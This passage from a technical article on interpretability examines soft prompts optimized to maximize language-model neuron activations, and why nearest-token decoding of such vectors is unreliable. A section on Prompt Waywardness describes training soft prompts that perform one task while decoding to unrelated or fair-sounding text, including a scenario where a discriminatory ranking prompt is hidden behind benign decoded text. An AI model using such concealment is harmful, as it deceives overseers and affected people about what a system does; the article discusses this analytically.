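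*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a study in which researchers taught language models invented words, includes a similar warning about plots of internal activations. In a high-dimensional cloud, almost any point lies outside the others along the direction from them to it, so a plot chosen to show that direction can make an arbitrary point look separate. The researchers therefore repeated their measurements with ordinary prompts in place of the invented word. A similar comparison would make the BERT plot more informative.

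### Does high dimension explain the low cosines?

*Language Model Features* disputes the conclusion that optimized embeddings are unlike real ones. Its main objection is that cosine similarities depend heavily on the number of dimensions and get smaller as it increases. If so, a value such as 0.24 might be expected in a high-dimensional space, even for a vector that resembles a word.

The objection is correct for unrelated vectors, whose cosines get closer to zero as dimensions increase. Two random directions typically have a cosine of around ±0.036 in BERT's 768 dimensions and ±0.016 in 4,096. But adding dimensions does not by itself reduce the cosine between similar vectors. A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself in any number of dimensions, and "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine of 0.67 in 768. Because the chance level falls as dimensions increase, a given cosine is stronger evidence of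 similarity in more dimensions. A cosine of 0.124 would be about twice the chance level in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. In BERT's 768 it is at or below chance, so even after accounting for dimension, the BERT result is not evidence of similarity.

The article also gives an example from the 7-billion-parameter Llama. An optimized vector that decoded to "calling" had a much higher cosine similarity to "calling" than "calling" has to "called". If typical, this would be a counterexample, since two forms of one verb should be fairly similar. But the article gives no numbers and describes only one vector, without stating how many others were examined, so this one may have been unusually close to a word.

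Its second argument is that gradient descent on embeddings can recover a text exactly from the model's output on that text, which would be nearly impossible if optimized embeddings never resembled real ones. But in that task the target output comes from a real text, so at least one correct solution consists of real tokens. When one maximizes a neuron's activation, no optimal solution is guaranteed to consist of real tokens.

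In the article's GPT-2 experiments, an exhaustive search over the vocabulary found that the best single tokens for the first four neurons of the first block were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". The article acknowledges that gradient descent finds different tokens, which agrees with the 99.7% mismatch in BERT.

### Evidence from newer models

Both published averages come from small, old models. No one appears to have made this kind of measurement for neurons in models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that trained input vectors for other purposes.

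Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that was trained further, for example in mathematics. Each vector started at the embedding of a real token. In six models, including ones from the GPT-OSS, MiMo and Nemotron families, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other after training. But in five of the six, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting token had dropped to between 0.25 and 0.34, an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

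Both findings make sense in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a vector moves away from its starting token at right angles, its cosine to that token is

1 / √(1 + r²)

where r is the distance it has moved, divided by the token's length. A cosine of 0.25 to 0.34 means that the vector has moved about three to four times the length of the token. But if the movement is unrelated to any other token, those tokens have cosines of only around 0.1 or less, so the starting token remains the nearest by a wide margin. For someone visualizing a neuron, this is a reason to be careful with starts at real tokens. The decoded word may simply be the one the run began with, and a cosine well above chance would not rule this out.

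GPT-OSS was the exception. Its vectors kept a median cosine of 0.999 to their starting tokens, which would normally mean that they had barely turned. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) suggests another possible explanation. It compared six large recent models and found that the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic (unevenly spread over directions) as those of the next model. When all tokens share one dominant direction, even unrelated tokens can have cosines close to 1, so *Kronecker Embeddings* subtracts the average embedding before computing cosines. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller, 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, so this explanation may not apply to their result, but raw cosine is a risky measure of distance in this model family.

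Another baseline, which doesn't depend on random directions, is the distance from real tokens to their own nearest neighbours. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* trained the input vector of an invented word in versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo and compared its distance from the nearest token with the same distance for 5,000 sampled tokens. In Gemma, the trained vectors were more isolated than 66% to 78% of real tokens, and in Qwen, more isolated than 19% to 97%, depending on the task. In OLMo, they stayed close to the word "thing", with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80, and were closer to a real token than 94% to 98% of the sampled tokens are to their nearest neighbours. A vector trained to carry a meaning can therefore stay as close to the vocabulary as ordinary words are to each other, but nobody has shown this for a vector trained to maximize one neuron.

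## Why does gradient ascent leave the tokens behind?

Gradient ascent ends far from real tokens mainly because nothing in the objective keeps it near them, and because a vector that can move in any direction gains several times as much activation as one that has to stop at a token. Both reasons follow from the vocabulary size and the number of dimensions. How much the model's nonlinear layers add has to be measured, and the measurements so far are mostly indirect.

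### One number and hundreds of free coordinates

The objective f(E) depends only on the activation, so a token embedding has no advantage over any other vector that produces the same activation. Training doesn't give token embeddings an advantage either. The token part of BERT's input always came from M during training, so nothing directly shaped how its neurons behave on other vectors.

Fixing one activation also constrains the input very little. With T free vectors of d numbers each, f(E) = c is a single equation in T × d unknowns, and its solutions generally form a surface with T × d − 1 dimensions. For one free vector in BERT, that is 767 dimensions. The maximum activation may occur at a single point, but a run that stops at a lower activation could have stopped at countless other points with the same activation.

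For a linear neuron f(e) = g · e, every step of gradient ascent goes in the direction g, so the part of the random start perpendicular to g never changes. If the run moves the vector by a distance equal to the length of that part, half of the final vector's squared length is still random noise, which has no effect on the neuron but does affect which token is nearest.

The run is also extremely unlikely to reach a token by chance. If each of BERT's 30,522 tokens were at the centre of a ball with half the radius of the region containing the vectors, each ball would have 2⁻⁷⁶⁸ of the region's volume, because the space has 768 dimensions. Together, the balls would fill at most about 10⁻²²⁷ of the region.

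These arguments are derivations, but one experiment measured how widely the solutions can scatter. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one free vector in front of a text and optimized it until the frozen model predicted every token correctly. They repeated this from several random starting vectors for each 64-token passage, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Almost no two vectors for the same passage had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the similarities overlapped substantially with those between vectors for different passages. In every case they examined, the model also made errors somewhere on the straight line between two vectors that both worked perfectly.

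Exciting one neuron constrains a vector much less than getting 64 tokens right, which suggests that solutions for a neuron scatter at least as widely. But Kuratov and colleagues stopped as soon as a vector worked, whereas someone visualizing a neuron continues until the activation levels off, so different starts may lead to the same peak. Erhan and colleagues found roughly this in their small image models. The question is open for language models, because Baeumel and colleagues do not report how similar two BERT vectors for the same neuron are when their starts differ.

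### What a free vector gains over a token

Underdetermination explains why the run need not end at a token. It doesn't explain why free vectors reach so much higher activations. For that, compare a free vector and a token that are equally far from the starting point e₀. For a small move Δ, the activation changes by about the dot product of Δ with the gradient g:

f(e₀ + Δ) ≈ f(e₀) + g · Δ

A free vector can move a distance r straight along g and gain r‖g‖. A token at the same distance lies in some other direction, so it gains r‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between its direction and g. The best token is the one with the largest cosine, which gives

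gain of free vector / gain of best token = 1 / (largest cosine)

If the neuron has no special relation to any word, the largest cosine between the gradient and a token embedding is the one expected by chance. For BERT this is about 0.15, so the free vector gains about 7 times as much as the best of the 30,522 tokens. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, the ratio is about 14. If the gradient had a cosine of 0.5 with some word's embedding, that word would achieve half the free vector's gain.

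Using more positions doesn't change the ratio of the token's gain to the free vector's gain, because each position adds to both in the same proportion. A larger vocabulary raises the ratio very little, because the chance-level cosine depends much less on V than on d. Offsetting a doubling of d would require roughly squaring the vocabulary size, which for BERT means going from 30,522 tokens to over 900 million.

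The same approximation is useful for searching over real tokens. *Distribution Prompting* (2025), a study of which next-token probabilities a prompt can produce, updates a prompt from left to right, choosing the token that the gradient favours most at each position. The gradient therefore contains information about which tokens are better, but even the best token can be poor compared with a vector that follows the gradient exactly.

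Baeumel and colleagues measured a ratio of 33 in BERT, almost five times the linear estimate. The optimized vectors are slightly longer, but this explains little of the difference.

Part of the gap may come from comparing activations instead of gains. The derivation is about the increase over a starting activation b, so the relevant ratio is (42.5 − b) / (1.28 − b). This is 33 if b is 0, 19 if b is −1, and 7 if b is −5.6. Baeumel and colleagues do not report the activation for a typical word. A value as low as −5.6 seems unlikely when the best words average 1.28, but even a slightly negative b would lower the ratio considerably.

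Nonlinear layers probably account for much of the rest. Each neuron that Baeumel and colleagues maximized is a weighted sum of 3,072 intermediate neurons in BERT's MLP, which output almost nothing until their input is high enough. Suppose the best word gives an intermediate neuron an input of 1, a free vector gives it 6.8, and the neuron passes on only what exceeds 0.8. The outputs are then 0.2 and 6.0, so a ratio of about 7 has become 30. When an intermediate neuron switches on during gradient ascent, the gradient also changes, and later steps can follow the new gradient, whereas a token's embedding is fixed.

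A single layer is enough to produce this whole advantage. In the measurements by Baeumel and colleagues, the ratio is about 37 in layer 1 and somewhat lower in layer 12, so the later layers do not increase it.

Another of their results contradicts the purely linear picture. If the neuron were linear and the run started near zero, the optimized vector would point along g, and its nearest token by cosine would also be the token that activates the neuron most, apart from the effect of differences in embedding length. In BERT, these two tokens were the same for only 0.3% of neurons. Nonlinear layers, noise left over from the starting vector, or both must be responsible.

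### What can a longer vector gain?

The linear estimate compares vectors at equal distances, but gradient ascent can also make a vector longer. Whether that raises the activation depends on where the model normalizes its vectors. Layer normalization takes a vector x, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each coordinate:

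N(x) = γ(x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

Doubling x doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so N(2x) = N(x). Llama's simpler version divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and it also removes the length of x.

BERT normalizes the sum of the token, position and segment vectors before the first layer, and normalizes the residual stream again after every attention block and MLP. Lengthening the free vector therefore only helps it outweigh the position and segment vectors added to it. If the sum of the position and segment vectors is at right angles to the free vector and equally long, adding it changes the free vector's direction by 45 degrees. If the free vector is 10 times as long, the change is only about 6 degrees, so lengthening it further has almost no effect.

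Baeumel and colleagues report lengths of 21.8 and 16.9 for vectors after this first normalization. If γ were 1 and β were 0 throughout, all these vectors would have length √768, or 27.7. The difference between 21.8 and 16.9 therefore reflects only which coordinates the vectors use, and the token part could have grown to any size before normalization. This is a stronger reason to rule out length as the cause of the high activations than the small difference between the two lengths.

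Normalization may also explain their unusual step size of 100. If the starting weights were independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the starting vector would be about √30,522, or 175, times as long as a typical token embedding. When only direction matters, a vector 175 times as long has a gradient 175 times smaller and must move 175 times as far to turn by the same angle, so each step turns it about 30,000 times less. Optimizing token weights instead of the vector makes steps about 40 times longer on average, if tokens have a length of around 1, but this offsets only a small part of the reduction. Small step sizes would hardly turn the vector, which fits the report that smaller values didn't converge.

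GPT-2 and Llama normalize before each block instead. The block receives a normalized copy of the stream, and the model adds its output to the stream itself, which keeps its length:

h ← h + block(N(h))

Each block's input has a fixed scale, so its output is bounded however long h is. If the free vector is very long, the earlier layers' outputs are too small to change the direction of the stream at that position. An MLP neuron in layer 20 then receives almost the same input as it would without the 19 layers before it. Its activation may be very high, but the result shows only which raw input direction the neuron's own weights respond to most strongly, not how words lead the model to activate that neuron.

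| Normalization | Target | What extra length can add |
|---|---|---|
| After each block (BERT) | Any neuron | Outweighs the position and segment vectors, then nothing |
| Before each block (GPT-2, Llama) | MLP neuron | Outweighs the earlier layers' outputs, then nothing |
| Before each block (GPT-2, Llama) | Coordinate of the stream, or a sparse-autoencoder latent that reads the stream directly | Grows without limit |

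The last row covers the direct path from input to target, which exists for latents as well as single coordinates of the residual stream. For a latent with encoder weights wᵢ, gradient ascent can keep adding wᵢ to the input, so the optimized vector points more and more along wᵢ. Anyone who wants the token nearest to wᵢ can look it up without running an optimization.

### The likeness to adversarial examples

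An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For instance, changing a photograph too slightly for people to see can make a classifier name the wrong object. One common explanation is that many tiny changes add up when they all push in the same direction.

We can understand the linear estimate for tokens in the same way. Suppose for simplicity that the gradient's 768 coordinates all have the same size and differ only in sign. A free vector can match all 768 signs. An unrelated word matches 384 on average, and the best of 30,522 unrelated words matches about 441. Its 327 mismatches cancel 327 of those matches, which leaves a surplus of 114, about a seventh of the free vector's 768. The free vector has the advantage because hundreds of its coordinates all agree with the gradient, and no single coordinate has to be unusual.

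Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, suggests that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because their inputs have many more dimensions than their outputs. An ImageNet image, for example, has 150,528 numbers, while a typical classifier chooses among 1,000 classes. Language models are convenient for testing this idea because the size of both the input and the output can be varied. Fort added an optimized perturbation to the embeddings at the start of a random text, chose random tokens as targets, and counted how many of the following tokens he could make match them exactly.

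In Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 numbers, Fort could dictate about 24 output tokens by changing the vector at one position, and this number grew in proportion to the number of positions he changed. When he replaced input tokens instead, he needed about 8 replacements to dictate one output token. Changing one vector therefore gave about 190 times as much control as replacing one token. But at 16 bits per number, a vector also has about 520 times as many bits to set as a token, so Fort concludes that the two methods are about equally effective per bit. On this account, tokens do poorly because choosing one of 50,304 options sets only about 16 bits, not because the model responds badly to tokens.

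In most of the other models he tested, dictating one token took between 15 and 28 input dimensions, though Phi-1 needed 48. These similar figures support his explanation but don't prove it. If he is right, maximizing a single neuron is an extreme case, because there are 768 free numbers to control just one activation.

Soft prompts differ from adversarial examples in two ways, though. Unlike an adversarial image, which stays close to a real photograph, an unconstrained soft prompt isn't tied to any real text. We can also recognize an adversarial image as a failure because we know the correct answer. A neuron has no correct answer, so calling its optimized input adversarial can only mean that the input excites the neuron in a way that ordinary text does not.

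### How much can one vector carry?

Fort's results come from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Kuratov and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion and looked for the longest text a single vector could store. They placed the vector before the text, optimized it for up to 5,000 steps, and scored the model's prediction of each token given the correct earlier tokens. With one vector of 4,096 numbers, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced book passages of up to 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy.

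Some of those tokens are easy to guess from the text before them, so the vector doesn't have to store them all. To rule out guessing, Kuratov and colleagues also used random words, and the vector still stored up to 792 tokens. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave about the same results as the books, so the results weren't just due to memorized training text. With smaller models, the vector stored much less, reaching 80 tokens of book text and 65 of random words for Pythia-160M.

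Even these vectors use only part of the room they have. If a vector has d numbers of b bits each, it cannot specify more than

L = d × b / log₂ V

tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 16-bit numbers and 128,256 tokens, L is about 3,860. With random words, the vector added an average of 623 correct predictions to what the model got right without it, or about 16% of this limit. An ordinary token carries at most 17 bits in the same 4,096 numbers, which is enough to specify just one token.

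Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove a similar difference for an idealized case. If a model always picks the most likely next token, changing one input token can produce at most V different continuations. They construct a small transformer in which one free vector can produce all Vᴺ continuations of length N. The vector has N coordinates, each encoding one of the tokens to be produced.

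They chose this transformer's weights by hand, so the proof shows what is possible rather than what trained models do. They also tested LLaMA-7B, where the 32,000 tokens led to 24,426 different continuations in total. Varying one free vector led to at least 46,812, though they did not search exhaustively. That is less than twice as many, so Kuratov and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for trained models.

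Soft prompts have limits despite their greater capacity. Petrov and colleagues show that free vectors placed before a text cannot change how an attention layer divides its attention among the text's tokens relative to one another. The vectors can only add a bias to the layer's output in a fixed direction. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorize certain datasets, however long the soft prompt is.

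Other theoretical work studies whether soft prompts can make a fixed transformer approximate any function in some broad class. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) lists several earlier proofs that they can, under certain assumptions. But *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the constructions in such proofs do not describe real pretrained models. One construction would need more prompt vectors than there are atoms in the universe to memorize two short examples.

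*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses soft prompts to test which abilities a model has. In Pythia-410M, one free vector reduced the cross-entropy loss on repeating a one-token string from 19.8 to 0.16. In chess, a smaller Pythia model kept improving as vectors were added, up to about 512, but still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby argues that soft prompts are powerful because optimized vectors can use any mechanism in the model, while token embeddings mainly serve ordinary text prediction.

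All of these studies concern a model's output. They show that a vector at one input position can cause far more distinct behaviours than the vocabulary's tokens can, but not how strongly a given neuron can activate. The measurements in BERT are still the most direct evidence of that. The capacity results make those measurements less surprising, since the vocabulary covers only a tiny part of what the rest of the network can respond to.

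### Is "manifold" the right word?

Researchers often say that optimized vectors have left the token manifold. A manifold is a space that looks flat close up, like the surface of a sphere, and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. Token embeddings are a finite set of points, so the term can only mean that they lie on or near a smooth surface. If they did, one could move gradually from word to word along the surface, and an optimized vector's distance from it would be a natural measure of how unlike a word the vector is.

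*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this idea by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token. If tokens are spread over a smooth surface with k dimensions, this count grows in proportion to rᵏ for small r. On a two-dimensional surface, for example, doubling r quadruples the count. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should therefore be a straight line with slope k. A statistically significant bend in the line is evidence against a smooth surface around that token.

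They ran this test on every token in four models and corrected for the large number of tests:

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the test | Middle half of the local dimension estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 20 to 531 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 throughout |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 9 to 220 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 to 235 |

The table gives the dimensions estimated at small distances. At larger distances, most estimates were much lower, with medians between 5 and 14.

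Only about 0.1% of tokens fail the test in each model, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so in principle one definite exception is enough to rule it out. Robinson and colleagues stress that failing to reject the hypothesis is uninformative, so the results for the other tokens don't support it. The variation in local dimension is probably more important for soft prompts. A surface that has 20 dimensions near some words and over 500 near others is not a manifold in the usual sense. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier work that found isolated tokens in most of the models, with no close neighbours from which one could reach them gradually.

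The main weakness of their test is that it is valid only at distances below a limit called the reach of the surface, which is small if the surface bends sharply. They had to estimate the reach by looking at plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than they assumed, the tokens could still lie on a manifold, but one so sharply curved that distances along it would be numerically unstable. They also didn't test BERT, the model with the best measurements of optimized vectors.

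"Manifold" is therefore a misleading word here, because it suggests a smooth surface of meaningful points between the tokens. Nobody has shown that such a surface exists, and the midpoint between two token embeddings may be meaningless to the model. It is more accurate to say that the optimized vectors are far from every token. The measurements so far don't depend on a surface, since the cosine to the nearest token, the distance between neighbouring tokens and the comparison with random directions are all well defined for any finite set of points.

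## Why does the nearest-token string reveal so little?

Nearest-token projection keeps only the identity of the token closest to an optimized vector. Vectors with the same nearest token can affect a neuron very differently. Decoded strings therefore usually lose the effect of the vectors they replace, and even a readable string can be misleading.

### Vectors that share a nearest token

Cosine similarity ignores length, so if a vector decodes to some token, every positive multiple of the vector does too. The vectors that decode to one token therefore form a cone with its tip at zero.

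Suppose a neuron is linear with weights w = (1, 0.2), and the vocabulary has only two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (1.5, 2). Let the free vector have length 2.5, the same as B. Its activation is highest when it points in the same direction as w, where it reaches 2.5 × √1.04, or about 2.55.

| Vector | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Decodes to | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | A | 1.0 |
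| B = (1.5, 2) | 0.60 | 1 | B | 1.9 |
| Best free vector, (2.45, 0.49) | 0.98 | 0.75 | A | 2.55 |
| (0, −2.5) | 0 | −0.80 | A | −0.5 |

The best free vector is only 11 degrees from A, so it decodes to A. But replacing the vector with A loses 61% of the activation, and B would have been the better choice. The last row shows a vector of the same length that also decodes to A but gives the neuron a negative activation.

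B activates the neuron more in this example because its embedding is longer. If that embedding had length 1, B's activation would be only 0.76, and A, the nearest token, would also be the most activating one. Decoding by dot product would have selected B, because the dot product ranks tokens exactly as a linear neuron does when the optimized vector points along the neuron's weights. But length is unlikely to explain why the nearest token was not the most activating one for 99.7% of the BERT neurons, because BERT's normalization removes most differences in length.

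A larger problem is that cones have much more room in high dimensions. In BERT, "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine of 0.67, an angle of 48 degrees. If "couch" is the closest neighbour of "sofa", every vector within 24 degrees of "sofa" decodes to "sofa", because it is at least 24 degrees from every other word.

A linear neuron doesn't respond to "sofa" at all if its weights are at right angles to the word's embedding. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the neuron is scaled so that its highest possible activation is 1. Turning the "sofa" vector 24 degrees towards the weights then raises the activation from 0 to sin 24°, or 0.41, and turning it 24 degrees the other way lowers the activation to −0.41. By the chance-level estimate, the best of BERT's 30,522 tokens would reach only about 0.15. So some vectors that decode to "sofa" activate the neuron almost three times as much as any real token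 would.

Those vectors are much closer to a word than the optimized vectors in BERT are. Let e be a vector of length 1 with cosine c to its nearest token m, which also has length 1. Then e consists of a part along m and a part at right angles to it, in some direction u, and the activation of a linear neuron is

w · e = c(w · m) + √(1 − c²)(w · u)

For the average BERT cosine of c = 0.124, the factors are 0.124 and 0.992. The token's own activation therefore contributes only about an eighth of its value, while the second term depends on a direction that decoding discards. Decoding discards 98.5% of the vector's squared length. If c were 0.9, it would discard 19%, and the token would be a much better guide to the optimized vector. A decoded token is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports its cosine with that vector.

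### Curvature and longer prompts

Real neurons aren't linear functions of the input, which makes decoding even less reliable. Suppose the neuron in the two-token example outputs only the amount by which its linear activation exceeds 1.5. The free vector then gives 1.05 and B gives 0.4. A gives 0, down from 39% of the free vector's activation without the threshold, although the vectors and angles are the same.

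Something like this probably happens in BERT. Even the most activating tokens reach only about 3% of the optimized vectors' activation on average, so decoding can't keep more than that. If the neurons were linear and the optimized vectors pointed along their weights, the nearest token would keep about 10%. This comparison is rough because it assumes that an irrelevant input gives zero activation.

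Because of curvature, the gradient at the optimized vector also doesn't help in judging the decoded token. At a peak, no small turn of the vector increases the activation, so the gradient doesn't show how quickly the activation falls on the way to a token. Close to the peak, the drop in activation is approximately proportional to the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the drop. But decoding turns the average BERT vector by 83 degrees, far beyond the range where this approximation is reliable. Even among real words, near neighbours of a word that excites a neuron can fail to excite it.

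With several positions, the errors compound. Gradient ascent adjusts all the vectors together, so the third vector is a good choice only if the first two stay unchanged. Once tokens replace those two, even a token very close to the third vector could be a poor choice.

Decoding errors at different positions can multiply, as they do in attention. An attention layer determines how much one position draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. Suppose that after decoding, the query and the key each have a cosine of only 0.5 with their earlier values, and that their errors are unrelated. Their dot product then falls to about 0.5 × 0.5, a quarter of its former size. If an activation depended on the product of 20 such factors and each kept 90% of its value, the result would be 12% of the original. This is an unfavourable case, because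 if the positions' contributions were added instead, the neuron would keep 90% of its activation.

The best one-token prompt can be found without decoding, by testing every token. *Language Model Features* reports that the smallest GPT-2 can process each of its 50,257 tokens as a separate input in about two seconds. At that speed, testing every pair would take 28 hours, and testing every three-token sequence would take about 160 years. Decoding would therefore be most useful for longer prompts, but its errors are also most likely to compound in those prompts.

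### What happens when a working soft prompt is decoded?

One way to test decoding is to choose a target behavior that ordinary words can certainly produce, such as answering in German, which a user can ask for. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, optimized soft prompts that made two small models answer English questions in German.

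Akar began with a steering vector, a direction added to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. He built it by averaging the difference between the model's activations on German texts and on English ones. His target was the set of activations this vector produced in four layers, at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. He then placed 20 free vectors after the question and, without adding the steering vector, optimized them for 150 steps to bring the model's activations as close as possible to the target. The target is therefore a large set of activations rather than one neuron.

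Akar tested this on 30 questions and used software to detect the language of the answers. At the lower of two steering strengths, Gemma-2-2B answered 96.7% of the questions in German and Qwen3-1.7B answered 93.3% in German. He then replaced each optimized vector with the token nearest to it by cosine similarity. The resulting string produced no German answers.

The thesis doesn't specify which model or steering strength this last test used. Zero successes on 30 questions would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but even that would be a very large drop from over 90%.

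Some strings of 20 tokens do work, but nearest-token projection failed to find them. Akar also searched directly over tokens for strings that produce the same target activations. At the lower steering strength, this gave German answers for 53.3% of the questions with Gemma and 80% with Qwen. At double the strength, the rates rose to 86.7% and 96.7%.

A closer match to the target isn't always better. The soft prompts reached lower losses than any string of tokens, but at double strength Qwen answered only 70% of the questions in German, because many of its answers were empty. Akar suspects that such a strong vector pushes the activations to extreme values that the model cannot turn into text.

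There is little reason to expect decoding to work better for single neurons. Decoding failed even when the vectors had to match many activations at once, which restricts them much more than maximizing one activation does. But a neuron that responds strongly to one particular word might be an easier target than a change of language, so the German result doesn't prove that decoding will always fail.

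### Can a readable string be trusted?

Akar's string failed when he ran it, so it was plainly a poor description of the soft prompt. It would be more troubling if a soft prompt decoded to a clear sentence about something else. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues set out to create such prompts, and found they could make a soft prompt perform one task while decoding to almost any text they chose.

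They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five datasets in which the model has to classify short texts, for example by whether a film review is positive. For each dataset, they chose 62 target texts unrelated to the task. Of these, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. They then trained a soft prompt to minimize

task loss + γ × (average squared distance to the target text's embeddings)

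with γ = 0.01. Each prompt had as many vectors as the target text had tokens, and training started from the target text's own embeddings. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length from the same starting point with γ = 0, so that only the task mattered. They decoded by taking the token with the largest dot product.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the distance penalty | Accuracy with it | Overlap of decoded and target text |
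|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews in two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5, film reviews in five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews, news topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj, subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC, types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of decoded words found in the target text with the share of target words found in the decoded text. At 94% or more, usually only one word differs. One prompt decoded to a line of code that keeps a number between a minimum and a maximum, yet the model using that prompt still classified film reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy.

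Prompts trained to decode to a correct description of the task did no better than prompts trained to decode to unrelated text. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five descriptions of each dataset's task and trained prompts to decode to them. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6% relative to unconstrained prompts, compared with about 1.5% for the unrelated texts. So even a correct description doesn't show that the prompt works because of what the text means.

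The paper first gives a geometric explanation. Suppose a token's nearest neighbour is a distance D away. Every vector less than D/2 from the token is then closer to it than to any other token, so infinitely many vectors decode to it. The "sofa" example uses the same argument with angles. The proof requires a true distance measure. The paper decodes with the dot product, which isn't one, so the evidence for its own decoder comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

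The geometry shows only that many such vectors exist, and in principle they could all have the same effect. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that the layers above the input magnify small differences between them. Consistent with this, the loss in accuracy on SST-2 fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. But the larger versions also have wider embeddings, so this comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of embedding width.

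Prompts of four tokens were harder to control. On AGNews, their overlap with the target text stayed below 60%, probably because four vectors were too few to satisfy both aims. From about 14 tokens on, the overlap was nearly complete.

When the decoded text differed from the target, the changed word was sometimes related to the task. In one prompt for film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and the word "terrible" also appeared in the line of code. A prompt for sorting news by topic gained the word "Category". So the decoded text may contain a little information about the task. But other prompts gained "GoPro" and "Messi", and someone who didn't already know the task couldn't tell which words mattered.

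These prompts show that readability is no evidence of a correct interpretation. They were constructed deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary optimization tends to produce readable but misleading text. Misleading text is a concern if someone wants to hide what a prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that uses a soft prompt to rank job applicants and shows its customers the decoded text. The text describes a fair procedure, but the prompt discriminates against a minority.

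The result may apply only partly to neurons. A single activation constrains the vectors even less than a classification task does, so it should be possible to find vectors that excite a neuron and decode to a chosen text. But classification accuracy can stay the same when the prompt changes, whereas activation is continuous and researchers try to maximize it. Keeping the vectors close to a chosen text could therefore lower activation much more than it lowers accuracy.

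Patel and colleagues separate two properties that a decoded prompt should have, scrutability (a person can understand it) and faithfulness (it captures what the soft prompt does). They propose measuring faithfulness by the distance between the vectors and their nearest tokens, or by how much decoding changes the model's output or its performance. Akar's soft prompt clearly fails the last test. The prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained would probably do well on distance, since training moved them closer to real tokens, even though their text described the wrong task. Distance alone is therefore a poor test, and measuring the neuron's activation again on the decoded tokens is a better one.

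Patel and colleagues measure scrutability by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. They looked for a trade-off between readability and performance with RLPrompt, a method that trains a small network to choose real tokens. Because its prompts consist of real tokens, they are perfectly faithful by definition, so the results concern whether readable prompts perform worse, not how well soft prompts can be decoded. The task was again to classify film reviews from SST-2.

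| Prompt length | Weight on perplexity | Accuracy | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0 | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 tokens | 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 tokens | Perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 tokens | 0 | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 tokens | 0.01 | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager … |
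| 15 tokens | Perplexity only | 50% | Options Info Info Info … |

Optimizing for lower perplexity reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the prompts still had nothing to do with film reviews. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of readability, because "Manager Manager Manager" becomes easy for a language model to predict after a few repetitions, although it means nothing as an instruction. So the experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy and predictability, but it is less clear whether prompts that people can understand would also reduce accuracy.

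Patel and colleagues also trained real soft prompts, using the small model T5-small and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The best soft prompts reached 62% accuracy, while a method that kept the prompt at real tokens during training reached 38%, the same as no prompt. They interpret the lower score as a failure of the second method to converge. But about 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "yes" scores about 62% and always answering "no" scores about 38%. The soft prompt may have only switched the model from answering "no" to answering "yes", in which case there was very little for a decoded prompt to explain.

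### Strings that come from the decoder

Some decoded strings may not depend on the neuron's behaviour. The Llama strings in *Language Model Features* are the most likely case, because neurons 0, 1 and 2 decoded to the tokens with ids 0, 1 and 2. *OBSOLETE*, a web chapter on loading the tokenizer file of Llama 1 and 2, confirms these ids. If decoding picked tokens at random from the 32,000 in the vocabulary, the probability of all three matches would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

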